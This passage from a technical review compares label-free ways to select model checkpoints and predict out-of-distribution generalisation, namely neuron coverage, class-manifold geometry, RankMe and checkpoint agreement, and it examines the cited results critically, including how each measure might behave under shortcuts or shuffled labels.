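3. Estimate the density κ(s) of the neuron's states over all the examples, and cap it at a level r, so that coverage(s) = min(κ(s), r) / r.
4. Integrate the coverage from s = 0 to s = 1 and average over all neurons.

In practice, Liu and colleagues divide the range into bins and treat a bin as full once it holds a set number of examples. A neuron's score is the share of its bins that are full, with partly filled bins counting in proportion. The table compares this score with entropy for 1,000 examples and four bins, where a bin needs 100 examples to be full.

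| Examples in each bin | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 1.00 | 2.00 bits |
| 700, 100, 100, 100 | 1.00 | 1.36 bits |
| 940, 50, 10, 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 bits |

Coverage is therefore similar to Bansal and colleagues' entropy, but once a bin has enough examples to count as filled, adding more doesn't change coverage. Coverage also handles outliers better, because the sigmoid fixes the ends of the scale and prevents one extreme activation from stretching the bins.

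Liu and colleagues treat high coverage as a sign of good generalisation. Calculating coverage requires no labels, but it does require the gradient as well as the activation. They tested whether the gradient helps on a related task, recognising individual OOD images. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ImageNet images, the method also accepted 26.9 per cent of OOD images when it used both the activation and the gradient, and 45.7 per cent with the activation alone.

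### How well coverage chooses checkpoints

Liu and colleagues tested coverage for model selection on four image datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark in which each dataset has the same classes in several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained each network on all but one domain and measured its OOD accuracy on the remaining one.

They fine-tuned four architectures pretrained on ImageNet, with three runs for each test. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and they measured coverage, validation accuracy on the training domains and OOD accuracy every 300 steps, which gives about 17 checkpoints per run. The table shows averages over the four datasets. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which like Kendall's tau runs from −1 to 1, and the last column shows the result of choosing checkpoints using labelled OOD images.

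| Architecture | Rank correlation, validation accuracy | Rank correlation, coverage | OOD accuracy, chosen by validation | OOD accuracy, chosen by coverage | OOD accuracy, chosen with OOD labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 61.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 68.3% | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| ViT-T/16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 61.2% | 61.7% | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 73.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

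Coverage did better than validation accuracy on average for every architecture. The largest gain was for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the rank correlation rose by 11.61 percentage points and the chosen checkpoints were 1.07 points more accurate. This accuracy gain was about a third of what an evaluator could have gained with OOD labels. For ResNet-50 the share was about 7 per cent, and on one dataset, VLCS, coverage chose checkpoints that were 1.29 points worse.

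The 11.61-point gain is also an average over datasets with very different results. The gain was 18.61 points on VLCS and 19.30 on TerraInc, a set of wildlife camera pictures from different locations, but under 5 points on each of the other two. On TerraInc, validation accuracy was a weak baseline, since its rank correlation with OOD accuracy was just 0.01, and coverage reached only 0.20.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the correlations are low partly because testing on only a few domains gives a noisy measure of generalisation. On iWildCam, a dataset with 323 domains, the correlation rose as they used more of the OOD images to calculate it.

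The experiments used labels in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept only the training images that the network classified correctly. They also chose the number of bins, the steepness α and the number of examples needed to fill a bin by checking which settings ranked checkpoints most similarly to validation accuracy. So coverage improved on a labelled validation set in these tests but did not remove the need for one. An evaluator without labels would have to guess these settings, which can greatly affect the results. When Liu and colleagues used coverage to recognise OOD images on CIFAR-10, raising α from 100 to 1,000 increased the share of OOD images it wrongly accepted from 23.5 to 92.7 per cent.

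In a small experiment, they also trained ResNet-18 on PACS, another of the four datasets, with an extra term that rewarded or penalised an entropy calculated from the neurons' raw activations. Average OOD accuracy was 79.0 per cent without the term, 79.8 when training raised the entropy and 76.6 when training lowered it. Changing the entropy tests whether diversity helps more directly than correlating diversity with OOD accuracy across finished models, but the experiment covered only one architecture and one dataset.

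### Manifold geometry

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) study the shape that each class forms in a model's activations. They record the activations in the last layer before the classification layer, so that each image is a point and the images of one class form a cloud called a manifold. The classification layer has to separate these clouds with flat boundaries.

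Their measure of how easy this is starts by projecting the clouds onto a random set of directions. If N is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes stay separable at least half the time, a low N means that the classes are easy to separate. The theory they use breaks N down into properties of the clouds:

N = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)]

- **P** is the number of classes.
- **D**, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which the images of one class differ from each other.
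- **R**, the effective radius, is how widely a class spreads relative to its centre.
- **Ψ**, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when the network compresses a class without making it easier to separate.

The effective dimension D, radius R and utility Ψ give more weight to the points that matter most for drawing the boundary. With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, halving D from 10 to 5 halves N from 11.1 to 5.6.

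Compressing each class into fewer directions therefore helps a network with its own task. But Chou and colleagues treat both high effective dimension and high utility as good signs. They think a network that keeps only a few directions has specialised too much in its training data and discarded features it would need elsewhere.

This seems to contradict the work on intrinsic dimension, in which more compact activations went with higher test accuracy. But that work measured accuracy on in-distribution data, while Chou and colleagues measure how well the features transfer to new classes. The same compression could improve in-distribution accuracy while making the features transfer less well.

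### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Chou and colleagues trained several families of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, including ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet. For each architecture and optimiser, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four amounts of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks had training accuracy above 99 per cent and test accuracy between 88 and 95 per cent.

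Chou and colleagues measured OOD performance by freezing each network and training a new linear classifier on its activations, using either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, whose classes differ from CIFAR-10's. Networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly on this test. Ordinary accuracy and simple statistics, such as how many activations were zero, correlated weakly and inconsistently with the result. Effective dimension and utility predicted it well across architectures, optimisers and both OOD datasets, whether measured on test images or training images.

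The participation ratio, a much simpler measure of dimension, was also a strong predictor. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of one class along its principal directions, the ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 10 when there are ten equal variances, and close to 1 when one variance is much larger than the rest. This is probably the place to start for someone who wants to try the idea.

Chou and colleagues point out limits to the rule. When the OOD images were CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, altered brightness or other corruption, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks also have a very high dimension but generalise poorly, so the rule applies only to trained models of similar accuracy.

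Poor transfer to new classes is also different from reliance on a shortcut. A network that tells cats from dogs only by the shape of their ears might recognise them in any surroundings, but it would do badly on this kind of test because its activations would be of little use for telling car models apart. Chou and colleagues say that low dimension and utility are consistent with shortcut learning, which is a reasonable interpretation, but a test with new classes can't confirm it.

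### Two sets of weights for each ImageNet model

Chou and colleagues then applied the rule to finished models. The PyTorch software library offers two sets of weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever set had both the higher effective dimension and the higher utility would transfer better to nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

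The less accurate set of weights often transferred better. For RegNet_X-1.6GF, the newer weights raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0 to 79.7 per cent, but lowered it from 40.4 to 23.0 on aircraft and from 54.0 to 40.5 on cars. The older weights were better on eight of the nine datasets.

Chou and colleagues give verdicts for 15 architectures in the text, but their detailed results list 14, which fits the total of 126 comparisons. The rule was right in 92 of these, or 73 per cent. They compare this with 37 per cent for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but that figure probably covers all 20 architectures. For the 14 architectures in the detailed results, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in 40 comparisons, or 32 per cent.

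However, the even simpler rule of always choosing the older weights would have done almost as well, picking correctly in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67 per cent). The geometric rule beat it only because it picked the newer weights for one architecture, WideResNet-50, where they were better on eight of the nine datasets. The geometric rule did badly on ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, where the weights it picked were better on only one of the nine datasets. If many of the newer weights came from similar changes in training, the results for the 14 architectures are not fully independent.

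There is some indirect evidence for the rule. If the 37 per cent covers all 20 architectures, then for the six on which the rule abstained, the newer weights were better in about half of the comparisons. The rule may therefore have abstained where there was little to predict.

The method needs class labels to sort images into clouds. Chou and colleagues use 50 images per class, or 50,000 labelled images for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Using the network's predicted classes instead would remove the need for labels, but each wrong prediction would put an image in the wrong cloud. That might raise the effective dimension of a class, and so make the networks with the most mistakes look better than they are.

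### Effective rank for self-supervised models

An encoder trained without labels has no validation accuracy, so evaluators usually compare encoders by training a classifier on each with labelled data. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) proposed *RankMe*, which needs no labels. It estimates the number of directions in which an encoder's outputs vary substantially. A low value suggests collapse, a common failure in which the outputs for different images vary in only a few directions.

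The calculation starts from a table with one row per image and one column per output. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how strongly the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

RankMe = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

Four equal singular values give a score of 4. If one of the four makes up 97 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each, the score is 1.18.

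RankMe is also based on an entropy, but over directions instead of one neuron's bins. In practice the score has more in common with MI, because two neurons that always rise and fall together add one direction, while two unrelated neurons add two. RankMe takes much less compute than estimating MI for every pair, but like correlation it detects only linear relationships. It also doesn't distinguish useful variation from useless variation, so adding independent random noise to every output would raise the score.

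Chou and colleagues tested a similar measure, numerical rank, on their CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each class, it counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. Numerical rank predicted transfer well in most settings but not in a few, such as VGG-19 trained with the SGD optimiser. These networks learned from labels, so the result is weak evidence of how RankMe would do on the self-supervised encoders it was designed for. Chou and colleagues note that earlier studies of numerical rank mostly compared the layers of one network rather than choosing between networks.

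### Agreement between checkpoints

When developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, they usually save several checkpoints and keep one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, test a way to choose it that needs prompts but no correct answers:

1. Every checkpoint from the same training run answers the same n prompts.
2. For each prompt xᵢ, find the most common answer among the checkpoints, a*(xᵢ).
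3. Score checkpoint t by the share of prompts on which its answer aₜ(xᵢ) is the most common one, and keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

agreement(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[aₜ(xᵢ) = a*(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If three checkpoints answer a sum with 12, 12 and 15, the first two each gain a point and the third doesn't, whatever the right answer is.

Chang and colleagues compared agreement against two rules that need correct answers. One picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation questions. The other picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the reference answers. The main comparison covers 81 training runs in 26 configurations, mostly on mathematics, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Each run had 10 to 31 checkpoints. The table shows differences in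 accuracy on separate test questions, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Rule | Needs correct answers | Gain over lowest validation loss | Gain over keeping the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No | 0.90 (0.50 to 1.33) | 0.14 (−0.05 to 0.32) |
| Validation accuracy | Yes | 0.74 (0.38 to 1.14) | −0.01 (−0.27 to 0.24) |

Agreement did about as well as labelled accuracy, and the difference is too small to call agreement better. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, fixing the procedure before training. The gains over validation loss were again almost equal, at 1.08 and 1.05 points.

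Neither rule clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no data. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points on the test questions, but much of the best checkpoint's apparent advantage is luck. When Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by only 0.05 on the other. For agreement, the figures were 0.28 and −0.03.

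Liu and colleagues' main comparison for coverage doesn't include the last checkpoint. If coverage tends to grow during training and later checkpoints generalise better, part of coverage's gain over validation accuracy might come from choosing later checkpoints.

Checkpoints of one run probably share shortcuts because they learn from the same data, and agreement can't detect a shared shortcut. If most of them answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not", a checkpoint that has learned to read the whole sentence will get a lower agreement score.

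### What these measures would do with shuffled labels

Coverage, effective dimension and rank all favour models with more diverse activations, whether within a neuron or across directions. Favouring diversity, like always preferring high entropy, suits data with shortcuts but could pick the worst model when the training labels are noisy.

Coverage is probably the measure most likely to rank networks in the wrong order, because it is so similar to entropy. If a network's neurons spread their activations more widely as label noise increases, they fill more bins, and the noisiest network ranks highest. The cap would help only if each neuron reacted strongly to just one or two memorised images, since a single image fills a hundredth of a bin that needs 100. Liu and colleagues use validation accuracy to choose the settings, which offers some protection but requires labels. An evaluator who compared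 the coverage and accuracy rankings would notice if they ran in opposite directions.

Collins and colleagues found that label noise made most of the deeper layers harder to compress, which suggests that a high rank can also come from memorising noise. However, they used non-negative rank within each class, so the result may not carry over to RankMe.

The effect on manifold dimension is harder to guess because it depends on which images form the clouds. A network that has fitted shuffled labels must bring together training images that share a shuffled label, however different they look, so those clouds could be compact. Training does not require the network to bring together held-out images of the same true class, so their clouds could spread in many directions. The same network might then have a low manifold dimension when measured on the training images and a high one when measured on the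 held-out images.

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version of these geometric measures on networks trained with shuffled labels. They found that memorisation happened mainly in the deeper layers, where the radius and dimension of the clouds shrank. If effective dimension also shrinks, a low value would be a bad sign under both kinds of memorisation, whereas entropy gives no such consistent sign. In any case, Chou and colleagues' condition that the models have similar accuracy would rule out many networks that had stored a lot of noise, though checking it requires a small number of labels.

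Agreement might detect stored noise better than it detects shortcuts. If a model learns the general rule before it memorises wrong answers, as Du and colleagues' models did, its early checkpoints should mostly agree on new prompts. If stored noise then made a later checkpoint err, the errors would probably be scattered, which would lower that checkpoint's agreement score. But Du and colleagues' models stayed almost perfect on new questions, so there would have been very few errors to detect.

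Running all four measures on the same networks would settle much of this. The coloured and shuffled digit datasets are small enough to train several networks on at each level of alpha and beta, and the code for entropy, coverage and manifold geometry is public.
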